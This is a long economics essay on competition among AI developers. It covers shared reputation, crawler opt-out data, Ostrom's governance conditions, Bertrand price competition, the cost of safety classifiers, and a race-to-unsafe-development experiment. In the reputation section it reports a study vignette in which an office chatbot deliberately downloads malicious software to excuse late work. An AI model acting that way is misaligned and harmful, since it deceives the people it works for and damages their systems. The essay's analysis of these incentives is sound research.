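Some of what developers share cannot run out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom classified goods by how much one person's use leaves for others and how hard it is to keep people out. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she counts fisheries and groundwater as common-pool resources, because what one user takes is gone and newcomers are hard to exclude. She counts knowledge and weather forecasts as public goods, because they are equally hard to withhold but using them leaves no less for anyone else.

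Safety research that rivals can copy is a public good, so developers may do too little of it. Suppose a new testing method costs $3 million to develop and saves each of five developers $1 million in accidents. Together they would save $5 million, but none would fund the method alone because its own savings would be only $1 million.

A new competitor affects the two problems differently. In the deployment model, a sixth developer raises total deployment by b/d. In the research example, it raises the method's value to the industry from 5 to 6, but still no one funds the work. An analyst who expects more competitors to reduce published safety research therefore needs another reason, such as thinner profits or greater secrecy. Evaluators' time, unlike published research, can run out, because a team testing one model can't test another at the same time.

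### Public trust

The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called an industry's shared standing a "reputation commons" in 2002. If the public can't tell companies apart, it punishes all of them for what one has done. Each company then has too little reason to be careful, because its rivals suffer part of the damage from its accidents.

The commons model applies to AI only if an accident at one developer also hurts its rivals. Suppose the developer responsible for an accident loses 100 and each of its four rivals loses 20. The industry loses 180, but the developer considers only its own 100 when it decides how careful to be. If customers instead switch to the rivals, so that each gains 20, the industry loses only 20, and the developer has more reason to be careful than is best for the industry.

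Other industries provide examples of both. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal in 2015, other German carmakers suffered reputational damage equivalent to 34.6 per cent of their annual US sales, according to an estimate cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Gaining customers from Volkswagen reduced their net loss to 23.5 per cent. Boeing's troubles with the 737 MAX, by contrast, increased its rival's market share. The 737's share of combined 737 and Airbus A320 deliveries fell from 48 per cent in 2018 to 9 per cent in 2020, and had recovered only to 31 per cent by 2024.

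A problem that at first helps rivals can also hurt them as it spreads. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of American brewing in which a state's ban on alcohol led to more breweries in neighbouring states. But when too many of a state's neighbours had passed bans, the number of local breweries fell because the whole trade had begun to look illegitimate.

For AI, the most direct evidence comes from two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), each with about 700 Americans. In the first, some participants read about an office chatbot that deliberately downloaded malicious software to excuse its late work, and others read about one that did nothing wrong. Those who read about the bad chatbot thought worse of chatbots in general. A human assistant who did the same thing lowered opinions of human assistants by about as much. In the second experiment,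 the assistant had a name, and participants rated all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but one human's misconduct no longer lowered opinions of humans in general.

This suggests that people readily lump AI systems together. But participants were judging the morals of an unbranded machine, and a customer choosing between two well-known products has more information. The reputation commons probably covers accidents that the public would blame on AI in general, while a failure associated with one company's product should send customers to its rivals. Sales and new contracts at the other developers in the months after a serious incident would show which kind it was. A shared reputation also gives companies a motive to police one another, as chemical makers and nuclear operators have tried to do.

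### Open web content

Developers train their models largely on text collected by crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages. Copying a page doesn't use it up, but developers can exhaust site owners' willingness to leave their pages open. An owner who objects can list unwelcome crawlers in robots.txt, a file of instructions that crawlers follow voluntarily.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, tracked the instructions to crawlers at 14,000 sites whose text went into three widely used training collections. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text came from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 that share was between 5 and 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, the share rose within a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among the news sites in that group it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent.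 The increase began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that sites could use to block them, so some owners may have been acting on an objection they already had.

Site owners who restricted one organisation's crawlers often restricted others' too. When a site restricted at least one of the other organisations in the audit, it also restricted OpenAI in 92 per cent of cases, Meta in 52 per cent and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, in 32 per cent. Longpre and colleagues think smaller developers often escape restriction because administrators don't know about their crawlers. A little-known company can therefore crawl heavily while better-known ones face most of the restrictions.

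Later surveys count sites instead of text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the world's most visited sites. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026), published by a company that sells web scraping, breaks restrictions down by type of site. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports a crawl of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) samples business software and finance start-ups.

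| Date | Sites | Share with restrictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Million most visited | 10.6% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| September 2025 | Thousand most visited | 25.2% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 2026 | Newspapers | 64% bar at least one AI crawler by name | Zyte |
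| October 2026 | Five national domains | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) opt out of AI training | Lawenda |
| October 2026 | 569 start-ups | 3.2% bar at least one training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |

The samples differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but the same pattern appears in which sites block crawlers. Newspapers, which make money by selling what they write, have blocked many crawlers, but only three of the 569 start-ups, which want people to find them, blocked an AI search crawler.

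Lawenda found that website platforms and hosting companies had set 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones by default, which makes these figures weaker evidence of a protest by site owners. An opt-out that is on by default covers between 60 and 95 per cent of a provider's sites, while one that owners must switch on covers at most 2.1 per cent. A few companies can therefore close or reopen a large part of a country's web by changing their default settings. Lawenda also found that lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, miss about a third of the Slovak opt-outs because they leave out sites that bar the archive's crawler.

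The damage to developers seems small so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared versions of FineWeb, a training collection drawn from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 version to 0.26 per cent in the 2025 one. But the share of text that scored as educational rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since. One AI vendor told an internet standards workshop that there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opted out, according to the workshop report published by the RFC Editor. Developers can also keep what they copied before a site opted out, so newcomers lose the most.

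If developers lose little when sites block crawlers, they would have little reason to crawl less even if they acted as one company. In that case most of the harm falls on publishers, which makes this closer to the pollution case than to Hardin's pasture. Some publishers have responded by selling access. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several others admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while barring those of its competitors, which turns a shared resource into a private one.

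### When voluntary guidelines hold

In the deployment model, damage rises smoothly with every unit. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* instead assumes that ethics guidelines prevent harm if the share of people following them reaches a threshold p*. Each of N people starts with the same endowment and gives up a fraction c of it by following the guidelines. If the share of followers is below p*, there is a probability r that everyone loses a fraction m of the endowment, including those who followed the guidelines. Both r and m represent people's beliefs about the danger. Only their product matters, so a 50 per cent chance of losing a tenth has the same effect as a 5 per cent chance of losing everything.

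A member gains from following the guidelines only if the group would otherwise be one follower short of the threshold. With c at 10 per cent, rm at 50 per cent and a threshold of half the group, a member should follow if it believes its chance of being decisive is above 20 per cent. If each of the other members has a 50 per cent chance of following, that chance is 37.5 per cent in a group of five. In a group of 20 it is 17.6 per cent, which is too low to justify following.

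LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 people interacting in groups of up to 20. People tended to copy whoever was doing better and sometimes changed their behaviour at random. Cooperation did better in smaller groups, when cooperating meant giving up less, and when people thought failure would be worse. It also generally did better with a lower threshold. There were often two stable outcomes, one in which nobody follows the guidelines and one in which some follow them and the rest free-ride. In the group of five above, without the random changes, cooperation dies out if fewer than 24 per cent follow the guidelines at the start and otherwise settles at about 76 per cent. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small groups, voluntary membership and separate agreements on single policies, since a long list of demands is harder to accept.

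Having only a handful of large developers helps less than the simulation suggests. In the simulation, each group has its own threshold and suffers its own loss, whereas one careless developer might cause a disaster for everybody. Every developer in the industry would then have to follow the guidelines, however they are grouped, which is a demanding version of the stag hunt. With five developers and the same costs, each should follow the guidelines only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that each of the other four will. With 20 developers, it would have to be 92 per cent sure of each of the others.

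The model also leaves out competition for customers. In it, a developer that ignores the guidelines saves the cost of following them but takes no business from those that comply. If ignoring the guidelines brought a developer new business worth 40 per cent of its endowment, following them would cost as much as the expected loss it might prevent. No developer would then gain by following them, however small the group.

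### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

Ostrom found that the users of a commons often prevent the ruin that Hardin thought inescapable. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous people take too much from a shared resource, but they take less once they can talk, even though game theory predicts that talking makes no difference. Large field studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests in many countries also show that governments don't always manage such resources better than their users do.

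One of her first cases was a groundwater basin on the California coast, where water companies and other users had pumped out so much that seawater was seeping in. They met every month in a private association, but they also fought in court and asked the legislature and voters to create a special water district. Their self-government relied on help from public institutions.

Ostrom studied many such cases and derived eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. This section applies them to an agreement among the largest developers to limit dangerous deployment.

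| Condition | Do large AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly. Few companies can build frontier models today, but those few cannot keep newcomers out. |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Doubtful. The same speed limit costs a leader and a laggard different amounts. |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes for developers, but much of the damage would fall on people with no say. |
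| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Some developers admit outside evaluators, but rivals can't inspect one another. |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Mostly missing. A company can leave a voluntary agreement at little cost. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Missing. |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Uncertain, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. |
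| Smaller arrangements nested within larger ones | Weak, especially between American and Chinese developers. |

Farmers who share an irrigation canal can see the water level fall and adjust their rules the next season. Developers get similar repeated warnings about web access and public trust, but they might discover the limit for a catastrophic risk only by crossing it. If Ostrom is right, we should therefore expect developers to govern crawling and everyday incidents long before they agree on how to handle the risk of rare disasters.

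Web crawling already provides a partial test. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that collect pages both for search and other purposes, according to *terms.txt* (2026), so a site that blocked these bots to refuse AI training could also disappear from search results. In July 2026 Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20 per cent of web domains, announced that from September 15 its customers' blocks on training would also stop mixed crawlers such as Google's. A crawler that abuses a site's stated preferences loses the "Verified" status it needs to access the site, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*.

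On the day of the deadline, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a common approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site refuse training and stay in search. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple honour these refusals, but that robots.txt support for Microsoft's Bing was still pending. Cloudflare could block these companies' crawlers from a fifth of the web, but no company has comparable power over developers that deploy a dangerous model.

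## Price competition: the Bertrand model and the record of token prices

Customers can put pressure on a developer by buying from a rival, and the amount of pressure depends on how similar the two products are. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered the extreme case of identical products, and his reasoning implies that two sellers are enough to drive the price down to cost.

### How two sellers compete away their profit

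AI developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Suppose two developers offer equivalent models that cost $2 per million tokens to serve, including chips, electricity and all other costs that grow with use. Both charge $5 per million, and customers buy 400 trillion tokens a year. Each developer sells half of those tokens and makes $3 on every million, or $600 million a year. At that rate, it can pay for a $500 million training run in ten months.

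If one developer lowers its price to $4.99, it gets every customer and makes almost $1.2 billion. The other makes nothing until it charges $4.98. Undercutting by a cent raises profit whenever the price is more than two cents above cost, because it doubles sales and gives up only a cent per million tokens. The price therefore falls to about $2, which covers the cost of serving customers and leaves nothing for training. The developers have already spent the training money, so it doesn't affect the price. Even a developer that will never recover that money earns more by selling at $2.01 than by leaving its model idle.

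A developer that foresees this has a reason to spend $500 million on a model only if it will be better than its rival's. If customers would pay $3 more per million tokens for the better model, its developer can charge just under $5 while the rival charges $2. That premium disappears when the rival catches up. Price competition can therefore start a race even without a final prize, because only the leading developer makes a profit.

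Now suppose one developer adds a safeguard, such as a second model that screens every answer for instructions on making weapons, and it costs $0.40 per million tokens. That developer then loses money at any price below $2.40. If customers don't value the safeguard, the rival charges $2.39 and takes the whole market.

If the rival has no safeguard, the careful developer gains nothing by dropping its own, because both would then sell at $2 without profit. The incentive to drop the safeguard is strongest when both developers still have it and charge $2.40, because the first to drop it can earn up to $0.39 per million tokens on the whole market, or $156 million a year. A law requiring both to have the safeguard would cost them nothing in this model, because the price would stay at $2.40 and customers would pay for the safeguard. Developers in true Bertrand competition should therefore have little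 reason to oppose a safety rule that binds them all equally.

### What can protect a safeguard

A developer can afford to keep the safeguard if customers value it at more than it costs. If they would pay $0.60 for it, the developer can charge almost $2.60 against a rival at $2 and make a profit of almost $0.20. A bank might pay this much for protection against leaks of its clients' data. But a screen for weapons instructions mainly protects people who aren't customers, and it annoys customers when it blocks harmless requests. In some other industries, customers have rewarded the laxer supplier. If AI customers would pay $0.20 to avoid the safeguard, the developer's disadvantage grows from $0.40 to $0.60.

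Liability raises the costs of a rival that skips the safeguard. If the safeguard would have prevented the harm, and courts make the rival pay damages that average $0.50 per million tokens, the unprotected model's cost rises from $2.00 to $2.50, above the protected model's $2.40. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If the damage would be a hundred times what the company is worth, liability makes it count only a hundredth of the harm.

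Switching costs make a careful developer's small customers less likely to leave than its large ones. Suppose a customer has to spend $10,000 on engineers' time to test a new model and adapt its software. A customer that uses 20 billion tokens a year would save only $8,000 in the first year by moving to a model that is $0.40 per million tokens cheaper, so it may not switch. A customer that uses 2 trillion would save $800,000.

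A shortage of chips also weakens price competition. If each of two developers can serve only 60 per cent of the market, the cheaper one sells out and the other can charge the remaining customers more than cost. But the shortage also makes a safeguard such as screening more expensive if it runs on the same chips. A developer with spare chips pays only the running cost of the screening, while one without them also loses the revenue from tokens it could have sold.

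Repeated competition can prevent a price war, just as it can sustain caution. Prices are public, so each developer can keep its price at $5, expecting that any cut would permanently lower the market price to $2. For this to work with two sellers, each must value the next round of sales at least half as much as the present one. With six sellers, each must value it at least five-sixths as much, because a seller that undercuts five others gains more than one that undercuts a single rival.

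The most important exception is when customers do not regard the models as equivalent. Economists measure this with the price elasticity, the percentage of sales that a seller loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. In the Bertrand model it is infinite. If it is 4, the most profitable price leaves a gross margin of one quarter of revenue, so a model that costs $2 to serve sells for $2.67.

The Bertrand model therefore predicts that prices of interchangeable models will fall towards the cost of serving them, while the best models will stay expensive until a competitor matches them. It also predicts that safety work customers don't pay for will shrink first where models are interchangeable. Price records can test the predictions about prices, but testing the prediction about safety work requires information about the safeguards themselves.

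### Falling prices for cheap models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiled 62 list prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026 and fitted a steady percentage decline to each of three price tiers. The tiers are based on the price per million input tokens, the text a customer sends to the model.

| Tier | Prices used | Time for prices to halve | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
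| Economy (below $0.50) | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid ($0.50 to $5) | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship (above $5) | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The fit for flagships is so poor that Du concludes their prices follow no steady decline. This matches the prediction that cheap, similar models lose value while the best keep their premium. The prices of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also fit this prediction. OpenAI charged $15 for its o1 model in late 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for $0.55. Du infers that o1's price came from a lack of rivals rather than from its cost, though o1 may also have cost more to run. A month after R1 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at $75, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

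Du finds the clearest change in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. Du interprets this as the start of a faster decline in prices driven by competition. Du reports a 0.5 per cent probability of seeing such a break by chance, but this is too low because Du searched for the date with the strongest break and then tested it as if it had been chosen in advance. Only 16 of the prices come from before the break.

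The market also became less concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all the sellers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Du estimates that it fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the difference between two equal sellers and five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Du had no sales volumes and estimated the shares indirectly. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500, but American regulators lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines. Two sellers are enough for the Bertrand model's result if their AI models are equivalent, but even ten may not be if the AI models differ.

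The study's biggest weakness is its tiers. Du defines them by price, so a flagship that falls below $5 no longer counts as one, which hides some of the decline Du is trying to measure. Du also starts the mid-tier decline with GPT-4 at $30, although that tier stops at $5 and Du's own definition lists GPT-4 as a flagship. This makes the mid-tier decline look steeper and leaves an early high price out of the flagship series, which begins only in March 2024.

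Falling prices would be weak evidence for the Bertrand model even in a better sample, because costs were falling too. Du attributes nearly all of the cost reduction to better software and model design. A monopolist would also have passed some of these savings on to customers, so a proper test has to compare prices with costs or look at identical products.

### Identical models at different prices

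Open models come close to such a test. Anyone can download and run them, so several companies can sell access to exactly the same model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Between November 2024 and December 2025, the number of companies hosting models there grew from 27 to 90, and some models had more than 20 hosts.

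Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Hosts also change the prices of open models more often. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 per cent of weeks for open models and 0.9 per cent for closed ones. So far this is what the Bertrand model predicts.

But different hosts charge very different prices for the same open model. In some cases the standard deviation of these prices was larger than their average. Faster hosts tend to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues still find the differences surprisingly large. When a host raised its price for a model by 1 per cent, customers' use of that model through the host fell by only slightly more than 1 per cent. In the Bertrand model, it would have fallen to zero. Demirer and colleagues measured this change from one day to the next, so the drop may be larger over longer periods.

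Customers are even less willing to treat different models as equivalent. Despite the 90 per cent discount, open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Either the benchmarks miss something customers care about, or customers will pay a lot for a familiar brand, better support or more privacy. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also concludes that many users pay extra for quality or stability and that models are not yet a commodity.

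*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an honours thesis at New York University, estimates how customers moved between 53 models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. When a product's price rises by 10 per cent, use of another product in the same group (open or closed) rises by about 1.3 per cent on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1 per cent. If this is right, a cheap open model without safeguards puts much more pressure on other open models than on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

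Lisk also estimates that raising a product's price by 10 per cent reduces its use by less than 8 per cent. Sellers could then increase their revenue by charging more, so either they keep prices low to win customers or the estimate is too small. The estimate assumes that OpenRouter has half of the relevant market. If it has two-thirds, the reduction in use is 11 per cent, and if it has one-third, the calculation gives impossible results. Lisk also had to combine the models into 20 broader products because the prices of individual models hardly changed. The large difference between the two groups is more robust than the estimate of price sensitivity, though it also breaks down when OpenRouter's assumed share is small.

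### New models instead of price cuts

In the Bertrand model, sellers compete by cutting the prices of existing products. AI developers seem to compete more by releasing new models that offer the same capability for less. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. For a given level of capability, speed and other features, the price fell by 71 per cent a year, yet sellers changed their list prices in only 3.5 per cent of weeks. Weighted by use, the prices of models already on sale rose by about 11 per cent a year, because Google and DeepSeek each ended a low introductory price on a popular model.

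The price war of summer 2026 fits this pattern. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released new models within eight days of one another. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it on coding tests. According to the article, there may eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, which would reduce their margins. These companies were launching cheaper models, but DeepSeek raised the price of its V4 Flash model that August.

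Older models lose revenue share mainly because customers switch to newer ones. Zhang and colleagues find that a typical frontier model loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year. Rivals' newer models take about four-fifths of the lost share, the developer's own newer models take most of the rest, and price changes account for almost none of it. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, while in translation the study finds no decline during the first year.

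The prediction about the best models is therefore partly right. Developers charge far more for these models than it costs to serve them. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73 per cent. But developers have little time to recover the cost of training. To recover it with a gross margin of 60 per cent, a new version would have to reach sales at an annual rate of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. A developer can still profit from a series of versions, because its data, methods and know-how carry over to the next version and lose value much more slowly than each version does.

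For the two developers whose finances are known, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 2025 revenue, after the cost of serving customers, did not cover their models' loss of value. The estimate assumes that know-how loses value fairly quickly, and the result changes if we leave out what OpenAI spends on users who don't pay. If the estimate is right, developers can fail to recover their training costs even when their prices are far above the cost of serving customers. They would then make no profit, as in Bertrand's model, but because of training costs rather than because prices had fallen to the cost of serving customers.

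Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers invest too little in better models, because customers gain more from an improvement than rivals lose. This calculation includes profits and customers' gains but not harm from accidents, so it doesn't contradict the race models. Their sample consists of customers who can easily switch and doesn't include large companies with long contracts, which probably change models more slowly.

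### Why the first entrant may earn nothing

If new models take customers so quickly, a developer has a strong reason to release early. Mahmood's *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (2024), however, describes an advantage of going second. In the paper's setup, one company releases a model and sets a price, and a second company sees that price before setting its own. A customer repeats a request until the answer is satisfactory, so a model that succeeds half of the time needs two attempts on average. Customers therefore choose a model for each kind of task by comparing price divided by success rate.

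Suppose one company's model succeeds at 50 per cent of both coding and translation requests, and a second company's model succeeds at 60 per cent of coding requests and 54 per cent of translation requests. The second company can charge 20 per cent more than the first and still win the coding customers. If it charges only 8 per cent more, it wins the translation customers as well. If coding makes up 70 per cent of demand, the lower price is 10 per cent below the higher one but brings in 43 per cent more customers, so the second company chooses it and takes both markets. The first company earns nothing whatever price it sets, because the most the second company can charge in each market rises and falls with that price.

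The first company can survive if the second company's model is much weaker at one task. If that model succeeds at only 30 per cent of translation requests, its owner would have to halve its price to win the translators, and would earn less overall because it would gain only 43 per cent more customers. The first company can then keep the translators, as long as its own price is low enough that the second company would earn less by matching it.

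For two tasks, the general rule is to divide the second model's relative performance on its weaker task by its relative performance on its stronger one. In the first example this ratio is 1.08/1.2, or 0.9. The first company earns nothing if the ratio is larger than the stronger task's share of demand, which is 0.7 here. This can happen even if the second model isn't better. With success rates of 40 and 36 per cent, the ratio is still 0.9, and the second model's owner can win every customer by charging 28 per cent less than the first company.

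Mahmood concludes that a company that expects competitors should delay releasing its model until it is outstanding at some task where they can't match it. Choi and colleagues, in the race literature, also find that a company may wait, but to learn from a rival's deployment. Neither reason for waiting has much to do with safety, though the delay Mahmood recommends may also give a developer's testers more time.

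Mahmood's assumption that each company sets its price only once is more realistic than it looks, because developers rarely change list prices. The omission of serving costs is a bigger problem. Suppose both models in the last example cost $2 per million tokens to serve and use the same number of tokens per attempt. If the first company charged $2, the second company, whose model is weaker, could win customers only by selling below cost. The first company could charge almost $2.50 and still keep every customer. The pricing model's harshest result therefore applies when the later entrant's AI model is better or cheaper to run, not every time a company goes second. Mahmood also acknowledges that an early release can bring in data that improves the AI model, an advantage for the first company that his pricing model leaves out.

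### What safeguards cost to run

The $0.40 safeguard above adds 20 per cent to the cost of serving a model, but at least one real safeguard is cheaper. According to a summary by the investment platform Longport, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a classifier adds about 5 per cent to the cost of running the company's models. The classifier is a model that screens for dangerous content, such as information on biological weapons. For a model that costs $2 per million tokens to serve, 5 per cent would be $0.10.

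In the Bertrand model, a developer that raised its price by even ten cents would lose every customer. The estimates from OpenRouter suggest a much smaller loss. The range of price sensitivities in Zhang and colleagues implies that a developer would eventually lose between 3 and 9 per cent of its use if it raised its price by 5 per cent to pay for the classifier. For the safeguard that would raise the price by 20 per cent, the loss would be between 12 and 31 per cent.

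How much this hurts profits depends on how easily customers can replace the model. The table assumes that customers don't value the safeguard, that rivals don't change their prices, and that the developer chooses its most profitable price before and after adding the safeguard. It also assumes that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. Raising costs by a factor of k then multiplies gross profit by k to the power 1 − e.

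| Price elasticity | Gross margin | Profit lost if costs rise by 5% | Profit lost if costs rise by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 73% | 2% | 7% |
| 4 | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 81% |

The first row uses the 73 per cent margin from Zhang and colleagues. A developer with that margin can easily afford the classifier, while one with a 10 per cent margin loses more than a third of its gross profit to it. These figures illustrate the third prediction. If the price war of 2026 makes frontier models more alike, a safeguard that now costs a developer 2 per cent of its gross profit could become a serious burden even if its running cost stays the same.

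Screening is also a heavier burden on cheap models if it costs as much for a small model as for a large one. Ten cents is 5 per cent of the serving cost in the example, but Du reports that it is the entire price of a million input tokens on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer that sells at such prices has to use much cheaper screening or skip it.

Delaying a release probably hurts a developer's business more than running a classifier does. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a leading developer that released nothing new would lose about 16 per cent of its market share in the first month, more than the 3 to 9 per cent it would lose by charging customers for the classifier. However, a delayed model may win the share back once it appears, whereas a classifier costs money for as long as the model is on sale. Competition in this market therefore seems to put more pressure on developers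 to cut tests that delay a release than to cut safeguards that run afterwards.

None of these price studies records which safeguards the models had or whether developers weakened them when prices fell. The link between price competition and weaker safeguards is therefore an inference from the Bertrand model. Anthropic's classifier neither confirms nor refutes it, because a company with high margins could keep the classifier out of concern for the public, out of fear of lawsuits or because it costs so little. Comparing hosts of open models would be a better test, since they sell the same model at different prices. If the inference is right, the cheapest hosts should screen the least, and a host that starts a price war should drop its screening before it gives up anything that customers notice, such as speed.

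## Laboratory experiments on races between developers

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the payoffs and can change one while keeping the rest fixed, to see how players' choices change. Prices and release dates cannot show what a developer would have done under different payoffs. The drawback of experiments is that the players are usually ordinary people competing for a few pounds.

### A race for £2

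*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned a race model that Han had simulated with other colleagues into a two-player game. Each player, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, was paired with a stranger and ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

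The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe is the dominant choice in any single round because it earns more whatever the rival does and is also faster. But a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gets 2 when both choose Unsafe and only 1 when both choose Safe.

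At the end of the race, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything the player has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes second faces no risk of a setback and keeps the points from the rounds.

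### One equilibrium or two

Over nine rounds, players who make the same choice every time can expect the following numbers of points.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe, each gets | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe, unsafe one gets | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe, safe one gets | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe, each gets | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

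When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe, and they earn slightly more than if both were careful. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both players are careful and one in which both choose Unsafe. The careful equilibrium exists once the maximum risk reaches 51.5 per cent, and the Unsafe one disappears above 92.1 per cent.

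Even so, players should behave very differently at the two higher risk levels. A player should be careful at 60 per cent risk only if it thinks there is at least a 68 per cent chance that its rival will be careful, while at 90 per cent risk a 3 per cent chance is enough.

Fernández Domingos and Han also let players react to each other by adding two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win at little risk. At 10 and 60 per cent risk, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout. At 90 per cent, they start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. In simulations of this version, in which players strongly favour whatever earns more, they choose Unsafe 99 per cent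 of the time at 10 per cent risk, 98 per cent at 60 and 2 per cent at 90.

The two researchers built this version after seeing how people played, so those percentages are not forecasts. But in May 2024, before collecting any data, they had registered a weaker prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60.

### What people did

The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. People chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. The registered prediction failed (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). The study was too small to detect a very small difference, but it would almost certainly have detected one close to the fall from 98 to 2 per cent in the simulations.

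A second set of registered predictions concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not significantly predict how often players chose Unsafe in the race (p = 0.15), and the link was not significantly stronger at high risk than at low risk (p = 0.17).

The researchers added the version with 10 per cent risk after people's behaviour had departed from the original model. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than at 60 per cent risk (p = 0.027) or 90 per cent risk (p = 0.016). However, 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of players at 60 per cent risk and 43 per cent at 90 per cent. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

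The size of the risk may have mattered so little partly because a player can win by choosing Unsafe only slightly more often than its rival. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival chooses Unsafe in five of nine rounds. A player who always chooses Safe loses the race and ends up with 7 points. A player who chooses Unsafe in those five rounds and one more wins by half a step and can expect about 46 points, despite a 60 per cent chance of a setback. The table above compares only always Safe and always Unsafe, so it leaves out this more tempting strategy.

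### Copying a rival and falling behind

After both registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main findings come from this search, which they label exploratory. Such findings are weaker evidence than a successful registered prediction, because researchers who try enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

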